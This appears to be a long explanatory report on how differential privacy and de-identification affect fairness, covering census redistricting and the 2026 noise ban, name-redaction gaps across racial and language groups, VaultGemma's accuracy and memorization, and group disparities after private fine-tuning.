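Researchers drew 10,000 plans for nine voting wards in New York's East Ramapo school district, where a court had found that school board elections violated the Voting Rights Act. They estimated each voter's race from names and census data. In 6,774 of the plans, Black or Hispanic voters were the majority in two wards. The data with privacy noise added showed only one such ward in 56% of these plans and none in 2%. It never showed too many, so every error went against minority voters. These results come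 from one district, and the race estimates have errors of their own.

The Bureau responded to this and other comments by raising ε from 12.2 to 19.61 and revising the adjustment step. In the states the researchers had studied, the largest error in a congressional district's population fell from 2,164 people to 319. The higher ε also made the privacy guarantee about 1,650 times looser, as measured by the ratio of probabilities that ε controls. Errors in precincts fell only by about half, because precincts are not one of the six levels of geography for which the program controls accuracy. In the 2023 analysis, the published populations of precincts and block groups that were 30% to 70% non-White were still too low by about 1 to 3 people on average.

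Other researchers were less worried about redistricting. *Census TopDown* (2021) examined reconstructed data from Texas and found that map drawers could still balance populations well enough and detect racially polarized voting. Alabama sued, arguing that the noise would keep states from drawing fair districts, but lost on legal grounds without a ruling on the quality of the data. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data on State Level Redistricting*, compared millions of simulated state legislative maps. They found that legal thresholds can amplify the noise but Alabama's claim lacked support, at least for state legislatures.

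### Ballots and school funds

The Voting Rights Act also relies on thresholds. A county or town must provide election materials in a minority language if more than 5% or more than 10,000 of its voting-age citizens speak that language and know little English, and if that group's illiteracy rate is above the national average. Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, added Laplace noise to the counts behind this rule for 5,180 places, of which 175 qualified for help in Spanish.

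| Epsilon | Qualifying places that kept their help at least 95% of the time | Chance for the worst-placed one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | over 95% |
| 1 | 92% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 37% |

At ε = 0.1, Maricopa County, Arizona, with over 4 million people, always kept its help, while Knox County, Texas, with fewer than 4,000, kept it only 63% of the time. Both received the same amount of noise, but Knox County was much closer to the threshold. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) also found that errors were linked to distance from the threshold.

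An agency can reduce the risk that noisy counts deny help to places that qualify, without changing the noise. Pujol and colleagues used the noisy counts to estimate each place's probability of qualifying, and granted help whenever that probability passed a chosen cutoff. At ε = 1, this raised the lowest chance of any qualifying county or town receiving help from about 55% to 80%. The number of places that would receive help without qualifying also rose, from 334 to 870, so protecting small communities required extra printing and translation.

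In school funding, the bias was the opposite. The federal Title I program divides money among school districts in proportion to their number of poor children. Pujol and colleagues simulated this for 888 Michigan districts using noisy counts. Rounding negative counts up to zero gave the smallest districts too much money at the expense of the largest. At ε = 0.1, the smallest received about 10 times their proper share, while the largest lost 0.05%.

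The tenfold gain looks too high. The smallest Michigan district in the data had 8 eligible children, and adding Laplace noise and setting negative counts to zero gives an expected count of about 10.2, or 28% too many. The district would still gain, though, and the misallocation nearly vanished at ε = 10.

### Artificial records as training data

TopDown's final output is a file with one artificial record for each person, from which the Bureau makes its tables. Other programs also produce such synthetic data under differential privacy, so that analysts can train models on it instead of on real records. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) compared three of these generators and found that they changed the sizes of groups in different ways:

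- PrivBayes narrowed the gap between majority and minority groups.
- PATE-GAN widened it.
- DP-WGAN had mixed effects.

The changes grew with stronger privacy and with more unequal groups.

PrivBayes probably enlarges small groups for the same reason that TopDown puts people in empty blocks. PrivBayes estimates how common each combination of traits is from noisy counts, sets negative counts to zero and rescales the rest. If a dataset has 990 people in one class and 10 in another, and the Laplace noise has a scale of 50, the small class has an expected count of about 30 after negative counts become zero. Its share rises from 1% to about 3%, but the added records contain no new information about the class.

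PATE-GAN divides the real data among many "teacher" networks, which vote on whether an artificial record looks real, and adds noise to the vote count. If a class has few records, most teachers are trained on none or almost none of them, so they are likely to reject artificial records of that class, and the generator learns to stop producing them. With the imbalance set to 0.1, PATE-GAN failed to learn one class even with weak privacy protection. DP-WGAN, like DP-SGD, adds clipping and noise during training, which can harm small classes in the ways described earlier.

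A group's size in the synthetic data is a poor predictor of how well a classifier trained on that data will work for the group. Classifiers trained on synthetic data sometimes performed better than classifiers trained with differential privacy on the real data, but the study left the reasons for later work.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order numbered DAO 216-26, barred noise from everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The order ranks the methods that remain:

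1. Coarsening, which here includes rounding, is the preferred method for all products.
2. Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

The order names accurate and objective information as the department's primary objective and calls any use of noise inconsistent with its policies, but it does not explain what was wrong with noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), published in August, attributes the ban to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and trustworthy. It also says that the ban covers record swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that the order put coarsening first to maintain public confidence in the data.

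The evidence on accuracy only partly supports this reasoning. TopDown introduced errors into block populations that swapping had kept exact, but race counts were about equally wrong under both methods. The order leaves the Bureau without either method.

The Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of its data, "especially for small geographic areas or population groups." In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, lead author of the paper on TopDown, said that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail of the 2030 redistricting data and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable.

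Removing detail can also fail to protect people. If a table shows 100 people in a tract, 60 White and 37 Black, and hides only the Native American count, a reader can subtract to find that it is 3. The Bureau would have to hide a second number to protect the first. Abowd and colleagues warn that an outsider who learns a single hidden value from elsewhere can sometimes work out many others. They also say that grouping data into larger categories does not by itself stop the kind of reconstruction that swapping failed to prevent.

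Coarsening gives exact figures only for the areas and categories that the Bureau chooses, while noise lets users estimate totals for areas they define. Suppose 100 blocks have three Native American residents each, and each block's count has an independent error of about 3. A tribe or school district that adds up the counts gets about 300, with a typical error of 30. If the Bureau instead hides every count below 5, there is nothing to add up. The Bureau could publish an exact total for the whole area, but not for every overlapping area that someone might want, because subtracting one total from another would reveal the small counts.

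Other critics object to both the policy and the way the department made it:

- Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau had chosen differential privacy because, of the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, it kept the data most useful. He expects future releases to be either far less useful or unsafe.
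- Five associations of researchers and data users, in the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), likewise predict less privacy, less usable data, or both.
- Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect without public comment and overrides the agencies' technical expertise.
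- Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

The order does not relax the Bureau's legal duty to keep answers confidential. If coarsening the figures does not protect answers as much as the law requires, the Bureau will have to withhold them.

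The ban applies only to new products, so the 2020 tables remain available. Outside researchers who work with confidential records in the Bureau's secure data centers may still use noise in their own reports if they include a disclaimer that the views are theirs. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public feedback. It expects to finish the change by 2029 for the American Community Survey, its yearly survey of incomes, housing and other topics. The Bureau says it is trying to keep delays short, but the Association of Public Data Users wrote in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that the order had already delayed data from that survey indefinitely. In September, the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) noted that the order gave no details on how to carry it out.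 As of December 2026, the Bureau's August timetable does not specify which figures for small places and groups will still be published.

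## Names and identifiers removed from text

To remove names and other identifiers from doctors' notes, emails and web pages, a program first has to find them in the text. Several widely used programs miss Asian and Black names more often than White ones, and retraining them on more varied names narrows most of these gaps. Removing identifiers can also make a model less accurate. GPT-4 found fewer cases of unstable housing in medical notes without them. Replacing the names a program finds with realistic substitutes can hide the ones it misses, but this works poorly for a minority group if all the substitutes are majority-group names.

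### How automatic redaction works

Engineers use three kinds of redaction program, often in combination. The simplest matches patterns, such as the shape of an email address or the word after "Dr." Name recognizers are trained on text in which people have marked the names, and use the surrounding words to identify names in new text. General-purpose language models can also find personal details in a text when prompted to list them.

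Names are harder to find than phone numbers because they have no fixed format. "Johnson" is a patient's name in "Mr Johnson" but part of a disease's name in "Stevens-Johnson syndrome", as Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*. A program exposes the patient if it misses his name, and loses medical information if it removes the disease's. Recall is the share of true identifiers that a program finds, and precision is the share of its removals that are true identifiers.

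Meldau and colleagues trained BERT, a language-processing network, to find names in British reports of suspected drug side effects. They tested it on 5,042 reports, 71 of which contained a name or initials. Recall was 87%. The program left at least part of a name in 13 reports, but a reviewer judged that only three of these could be used to identify the person. Precision was 55%, so nearly half of the removals were mistakes. The program wrongly flagged only 0.05% of ordinary words, but there were almost 1,500 of these for every name. It removed clinically relevant information from about 1 report in 160.

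A name-removal program tested by Meldau and colleagues missed only one full name, which was Indian. The program found every other Indian name they put into the same report, and it found the original name in a different report. One miss cannot show whether a program finds some groups' names less reliably than others, because that comparison requires testing many names in identical text.

### The same notes with different names

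Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, ran this experiment with 100 hospital discharge records. They made 16 sets of 20 first names and 20 last names, which differed by sex, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were popular. They filled in each record ten times with names from each set, producing 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

The most popular names in the United States are all associated mainly with White people, so to compare races fairly, Xiao and colleagues used names of medium popularity, with first names ranked between 400th and 8,000th. They compared levels of popularity only among White names.

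The study tested three general language-processing libraries, three commercial services and three tools built for de-identification. It measured gaps as the average distance between each group's recall and the overall recall, which makes gaps look small. If three racial groups had equal recall and a fourth were 12 points lower, the measured gap would be only 4.5 points.

| System | Type | Recall | Precision | Gap by race | Gap by popularity | Gap by sex |
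|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | Library | 62.9% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Stanza | Library | 88.1% | 67.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| flair | Library | 97.4% | 92.0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | Commercial | 92.5% | 92.3% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Microsoft | Commercial | 96.0% | 66.4% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Google | Commercial | 86.9% | 60.9% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| NeuroNER | De-identification | 94.4% | 94.6% | 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
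| Philter | De-identification | 79.4% | 22.7% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MIST | De-identification | 75.1% | 47.4% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The racial gap was statistically significant for every system except Philter. All three commercial services did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones. NeuroNER had the widest gap by race despite its high overall recall, because it missed many Asian names. Average recall across all nine systems was higher for White first names that occurred only five times in the 2000s than for Asian names of medium popularity. Gaps by sex were small, and no system did better on male names than on female ones.

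Philter, a rule-based system, performed equally across racial groups, but it missed about a fifth of the names, and more than three-quarters of what it removed was not a name. flair had the highest recall and some of the smallest gaps between groups, so a hospital could get more equal protection without giving up accuracy. Choosing a better system would also help more than closing any one system's gap, since recall ranged from 63% to 97% across systems.

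The hardest names to find were often also ordinary English words or place names. An Dizon and An Son had the lowest recall, and Cleveland Spikes had the fifth lowest. Xiao and colleagues checked whether such double meanings explained the racial gap by comparing White, Black and Asian first names that all had another meaning, such as Faith, Prince and Long. For most systems, the groups ranked in much the same order as before, so double meanings lower recall but do not account for the gap.

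These comparisons use few distinct names. The test of double meanings had only five or six first names per group. In the main experiment, a single first name such as An makes up about 5% of the mentions in its set, so a few difficult names could noticeably change a group's average. The 116,160 mentions make the results precise for these names, but less precise for all the names a group uses.

Most systems found a name more often when the surrounding words matched the sex usually associated with it. This could leave transgender patients less protected if their notes pair a name with pronouns that don't match it. Recall was lowest in notes with long medication lists, where the surrounding words give few clues that something is a name.

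### Retraining with more varied names

Xiao and colleagues then retrained spaCy and NeuroNER on 1,000 clinical notes. In one version, they filled the notes with 160 names drawn from all 16 sets, and in another with 160 of the most popular names. They tested the retrained models on names they had not used in training, drawn from the same sets.

| System | Training names | Recall | Gap by race | Gap by popularity |
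|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | None (original system) | 62.3% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| spaCy | Varied | 95.0% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| spaCy | Popular | 73.7% | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| NeuroNER | None (original system) | 95.3% | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| NeuroNER | Varied | 97.8% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| NeuroNER | Popular | 86.5% | 6.5 | 11.8 |

Varied names raised recall for both systems and more than halved NeuroNER's racial gap. Popular names alone made both gaps much wider. The kind of text mattered too, since NeuroNER did not improve when the researchers put the varied names into Wikipedia articles instead of clinical notes.

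In the table, spaCy's racial gap in recall is almost the same after retraining, but the relative difference in missed names is much larger. Suppose one racial group accounts for the whole gap and average recall across the four groups equals the overall figure. The original system would then miss about 43% of that group's names and 36% of everyone else's, while the retrained one would miss about 10% and 3%. Every group would be much better protected, but members of the worst-off group would be about three times as likely as others to have a name missed, up from 1.2 times.

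### Redaction systems from 2025 and 2026

Newer programs showed the same weakness in later tests. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained several models on 1,000 English-language hospital notes with American names, addresses and phone numbers. They then replaced these identifiers in the test notes with ones typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers. BERT's recall fell from 99% to between 75% and 83%. Llama-70B, a much larger language model given a prompt and a worked example instead of training, kept its recall at 95% to 97%. But it masked too much, with a precision of 75% on the American version. It also processed only about 10 words a second, compared with about 2,000 for BERT.

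More varied training nearly closed the gap. When Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on every kind of identifier except the one in the test, recall was at least 98% for all five languages. Most models also found male and female names about equally well, with differences below 5 points. The models may do worse on real notes, because the same program, Faker, generated both the training and test identifiers, and it has few identifiers to draw on for some languages.

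Language models struggle to recognize names that resemble words for other things. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organization, disease, mineral or bacterium, such as the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing. GPT-5 found 72% of these names, and only 12% of those resembling minerals, compared with 97% of common American first names.

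Pham and colleagues chose these names and passages to be confusing, so the gap does not show how often a model would miss an ordinary uncommon name. In a sample of the hardest names, human volunteers recognized only about two-thirds as people. The study also groups names by what they resemble, not by who has them, so it does not compare demographic groups. Newer models have closed much of the gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of the unusual names.

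OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that marks personal details in text and can run on a laptop. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report a recall of 98% on a standard set of artificial texts. On a new set covering 13 other languages, recall ranged from 93% for Portuguese to 80% for Hausa. They warn that the filter may more often miss names that are rare in its training data or follow other naming conventions.

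An outside test, Uppala's *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), found much larger differences. It scored the same model with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The average was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for people's names. On names in news and encyclopedia text, the model scored 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI's own tests had given 0.88 for Arabic, which has a similar script to Farsi, and 0.90 for Russian, which has a similar script to Ukrainian.

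The two sets of results are hard to compare because the texts differ. OpenAI designed the filter to mark only private individuals, and encyclopedias mostly name public figures, so a low score on encyclopedia text may partly reflect that design. The design does not easily explain why Farsi and Ukrainian scored so far below English on the same kind of text. Differences in script are not the whole explanation either, since Italian and Portuguese use the Latin alphabet, as English does, and scored only 0.05 and 0.07.

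*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems for finding personal details, using 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a name recognizer, had an F1 score of 0.20. Privacy Filter scored 0.51 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64. The two language models, Claude and GPT-4.1, did best in all 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as religion and criminal offenses, while Claude found 77%.

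A redaction program with high recall can still miss a name in most documents. If each case file mentions 20 names and a program finds each name with 95% probability, it will miss at least one in 64% of files. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines redaction for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide whether to charge someone without seeing information that suggests the person's race. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the sampled cases. The researchers' own system at first missed some abbreviations, such as "W/F" for a White woman, and foreign-language text that could reveal ethnicity. Rewriting its instructions substantially improved the results.

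### Unstable housing in de-identified notes

Removing identifiers can also hide facts that matter for a patient's care. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, used GPT-4 to identify pregnant women with unstable housing from their medical notes. Researchers had read 539 notes and labeled 223 as showing current housing instability. GPT-4 then read the original notes and two de-identified versions.

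| Notes | Recall | Precision | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 83.1% | 202 | 41 |
| De-identified, real dates kept | 83.4% | 84.9% | 186 | 33 |
| Fully de-identified | 81.2% | 86.2% | 181 | 29 |

The last two columns are approximate counts calculated from the percentages. With full de-identification, GPT-4 found about 21 fewer cases, down from 202, and raised about 12 fewer false alarms. Ralevski and colleagues think the gain in precision is probably due to chance, since GPT-4's answers vary slightly from run to run. For notes that mentioned housing of any kind, recall fell from 78.1% to 70.4%.

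Some errors came from replacements that changed a note's meaning. The de-identification program replaced the cities or counties where some women lived with the names of medical facilities, and in one case with a jail. GPT-4 sometimes concluded that these women had unstable housing, or did not recognize that the note was about housing. Shifted dates could make a past period of homelessness look current. But keeping the real dates recovered only about 5 of the 21 lost cases, so most of the loss probably came from changes to places and other details.

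The study measures a loss for one condition, not a gap between demographic groups. Women with unstable housing are a minority of patients, and a health system that searched only de-identified notes would overlook more of them. Ralevski and colleagues also compared GPT-4's error rates by age, race and ethnicity, and found significant differences only in groups of fewer than five, which are too small to support a conclusion.

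### Filtering the text that trains language models

Developers of language models can also remove personal data from their training text. The filter for FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training models, uses pattern matching to replace email addresses and public IP addresses. The filter for Dolma, another public collection, also searches for phone numbers, masking the details on pages that contain only a few and dropping pages that contain many. Neither filter removes names.

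An email address looks much the same whoever owns it, so a filter for email addresses should treat groups more equally than one for names. Phone numbers vary more from country to country, and a pattern written for American numbers will miss others. The larger risk would come from also removing names. OpenAI lists preparing training text among the uses of its Privacy Filter. In OpenAI's tests, about 28% of what the filter marked in Hausa was not personal data, compared with about 7% in Portuguese. Those texts were full of personal details. Ordinary web pages contain fewer, so a larger share of the removals would be mistakes, as in the British side-effect reports.

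Filtering could therefore remove more ordinary words from a model's training text in Hausa than in Portuguese, while leaving more Hausa speakers' personal details for the model to memorize. Training with differential privacy would limit that memorization but would not restore the removed words. None of these tests involved training a language model on filtered text, so they show the filters' errors but not how those errors would affect the model's treatment of different groups. Meldau and colleagues cite studies in which redaction did not harm later language-processing tasks unless its precision was low. If so, the harm would be greatest in the languages and kinds of text where filters wrongly remove the most.

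### Replacing names with realistic substitutes

A program can replace each name it finds with an invented one instead of leaving a blank. This method, known as hiding in plain sight, makes any real name the program misses hard to tell from the invented ones. Meldau and colleagues note this advantage but prefer a placeholder such as "NAME" for side-effect reports, because invented names could worry readers and would be hard to explain to everyone who receives the reports.

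How well the method hides someone depends on where the substitute names come from. In an invented example, a set of notes contains 950 English names and 50 Vietnamese ones, and the redaction program misses 2% of the English names and 12% of the Vietnamese ones. It leaves 19 real English names and 6 real Vietnamese names in the text. The table shows the chance that a name in the released notes is real.

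| Replacement for the names found | English name is real | Vietnamese name is real |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | 100% | 100% |
| English names only | 2% | 100% |
| Names of the same origin | 2% | 12% |

If all the substitutes are English, any Vietnamese name still in the notes must be real. The substitutes then help hide English names that were missed, but leave missed Vietnamese names as exposed as blanks would. This could easily happen by accident, since Faker uses American names by default.

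The choice of substitute names also affects how well a model learns to recognize different names. Zambare et al. and Xiao et al. both trained name recognizers on notes filled with substitute names. Models trained on American or popular names found other names less reliably, and training on varied names largely fixed this. Their experiments did not test whether the choice of substitutes also affects other tasks, such as diagnosis.

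Using a language model to generate the replacement names could narrow the range further. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence. The models tended to choose names that were older, more popular and associated with White people. The study did not involve de-identification, but if a publisher used such a model to replace patients' names, minority names might be rarer in the published notes than among the real patients.

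Replacing each name with another of the same origin keeps every group represented, but a reader who knows that Vietnamese names are always replaced with other Vietnamese names can infer a patient's likely ethnicity, which can help identify someone in a small town. Drawing every substitute from one varied list, whatever the original name, would hide ethnicity better and still give a name recognizer varied examples. But the names would no longer fit the rest of the note, such as a mention of the patient's first language, and researchers could not use them to check whether a hospital treats groups differently.

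## Language models trained with differential privacy

A language model can still memorize the rest of a text after names are removed. Training with differential privacy limits memorization of any text, but the model then learns little from anything that occurs only a few times. VaultGemma, which Google trained this way from the start, scores well below an ordinary model of its size, and the gap is largest on factual questions. Google has published no VaultGemma results for dialects, other languages or demographic groups. In smaller experiments with private fine-tuning, accuracy gaps between groups mostly widened, while results on stereotypes conflict.

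### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. Google trained it on the same mostly English data as its Gemma 2 27B model, 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a privacy budget of ε = 2 with a δ of about one in 10 billion. The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together.

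Training took 100,000 steps, or about four passes through the data, on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Each step used a batch of about 518,000 sequences. Such large batches help the model learn rare kinds of text. A kind that makes up one in 100,000 sequences appears about five times per batch, and its clipped gradients can add up to about eight times the noise. In a batch of 256, it would have to make up about 2% of the data to appear as often.

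The loss in accuracy was still large. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for VaultGemma, for an ordinary Google model of the same size, and for a model OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
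| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |

On TriviaQA, VaultGemma scored nearly three-quarters lower than Gemma 3, which was trained without differential privacy, but on PIQA it scored only about an eighth lower. This would be expected if differential privacy mainly reduces a model's knowledge of particular facts, since a physical rule such as "wet floors are slippery" appears in far more training sequences than the name of a minor river. But TriviaQA does not sort its questions by how often the answers occur in the training data, so its scores can't show whether rare facts were lost more than common ones. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, which may explain part of the difference.

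Neither VaultGemma's technical report nor its model card (Google, *vaultgemma-1b*) breaks down results by dialect, language, demographic group or the rarity of a fact. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (May 2026), Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu wrote that they knew of no other public language model pretrained with DP-SGD, which leaves no second model to compare it with. Sinha, a member of the VaultGemma team, gave a talk in June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), about fine-tuning Gemma models on companies' own data.

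### Rare facts

In a blog post about VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that if a fact appears in a single training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from rare examples. If a model would give the right answer 1% of the time without seeing a fact in training, then at ε = 2, one sequence containing the fact can raise that to at most 7.4%, and two sequences to at most 55%. With three or more, the guarantee sets almost no limit. Sinha and McKenna also say that the model will generally know facts that appear in many sequences, but they don't say how many it takes.

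*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested VaultGemma's factual knowledge by having it write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A program split each generated article into separate claims and checked them against the real article.

| Share of claims that were correct | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
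|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| New articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Randomly chosen older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

The new Wikipedia articles date from after 2020, so GPT-2's training data cannot include them, while VaultGemma's probably does. The two models were about equally accurate on science. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has more than twice as many parameters, so comparing the two Gemma models does not perfectly isolate the effect of privacy.

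Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it by training GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned nothing even at that rate, a total of 900 repetitions.

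Those thresholds are weak evidence about VaultGemma, because the invented facts supplied only 580 sentences per epoch and private training works poorly on small datasets. A privacy guarantee of ε = 13 would not by itself stop a model from learning a sentence that appears 60 times. Clipping and noise hindered learning instead, as in the digit experiments.

A language model trained with differential privacy may generate a false fact where it has not learned the true one. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims about AI from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The private models spread their probability over more possible next words, which makes a wrong name or date more likely. For a rare subject, they can produce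 a fluent article with false details.

### What VaultGemma memorized

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training sequences and compared the 50 tokens it generated next with the originals. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text.

Most of those sequences probably occurred only once, and sequence-level privacy protects such text best. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of VaultGemma's size. Google has not released the training data, so the researchers could not confirm the passages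 were in it.

This is consistent with the guarantee because five copies of a passage in five sequences have a combined ε of 10, which allows a result to become up to 22,000 times as likely. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the stated ε of 2 applies to each copy separately.

### Accuracy for groups after private fine-tuning

Most developers who want privacy start from an ordinary pretrained model and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. This leaves the pretraining data unprotected but takes much less computation than training the whole model privately. Several researchers have measured how private fine-tuning affects different groups. It may make a model less accurate on text by or about a group, or make the model produce more stereotyped text about that group.

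Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, measured accuracy on blogs, product reviews, celebrity photographs and recordings of company earnings calls, at ε of about 1, 5 and 9. They compared ordinary training with group-robust training, which focuses on whichever group the model handles worst, so it needs group labels. The blog model classified posts as being about technology or the arts, and the groups were men and women aged up to 35 and over 35. In the table, the score is F1 for blogs and accuracy for photographs, and the gap is the difference in points between the best and worst groups.

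| Data | Training | Score, no privacy | Score, ε ≈ 9 | Score, ε ≈ 1 | Gap, no privacy | Gap, ε ≈ 9 | Gap, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | Ordinary | 69.9 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Blogs | Group-robust | 69.2 | 65.1 | 63.0 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Photographs | Ordinary | 95.4 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 55.6 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Photographs | Group-robust | 95.3 | 89.9 | 87.3 | 51.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

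With ordinary training, differential privacy widened the gap by 3 to 4 points on blogs and by about 20 points on photographs. The photograph task was to recognize hair color, and the smallest group was blond men. With group-robust training, privacy narrowed the gap on four of the five datasets but not on the earnings calls, where only 12% of the speakers were women.

Hansen and colleagues think the noise acts as regularization, which keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Group-robust training needs regularization because a large model can otherwise fit the few blond men perfectly, so that no group appears to do worse than the others. But their non-private version was a weak baseline because it did not use the heavy regularization that earlier work had recommended. On the American reviews, privacy lowered the group-robust model's score from 0.90 to between 0.34 and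 0.57, and a narrower gap between groups has little value at such low scores.

Private training can also improve a fairness score by making a model miss more of what it should detect. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments at five privacy budgets from ε = 0.5 to ε = 9. The groups in the study are the people a comment mentions, not the people who write it. On the larger of two datasets, with 216,501 training comments, the model caught 81% of toxic comments without privacy and 64% at ε = 0.5.

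Only 445 training comments mentioned transgender people. Accuracy on such comments rose from 67% without privacy to 79% at ε = 0.5, and the model's error rates on them came closer to its error rates on other comments. But 103 of the 129 test comments about transgender people were harmless, so a model that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the private one. Islam and colleagues attribute the closer error rates to the model catching a smaller share of toxic comments in most groups, which limited how much the groups could differ. On measures based on AUC, which do not depend on how readily a model flags comments, they found that private training increased bias. They used batches of 64 and the same learning rate for every model, so better settings might have reduced the harm.

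### Stereotypes in generated text

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the 82-million-parameter model DistilGPT2 on Wikipedia text and had it complete sentences such as "The woman should work as a". Another program scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. They also measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. A neutral model would do so 50% of the time.

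| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Difference | Prefers the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 60.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 57.3% |
| ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 60.1% |
| ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 58.4% |
| ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 58.2% |

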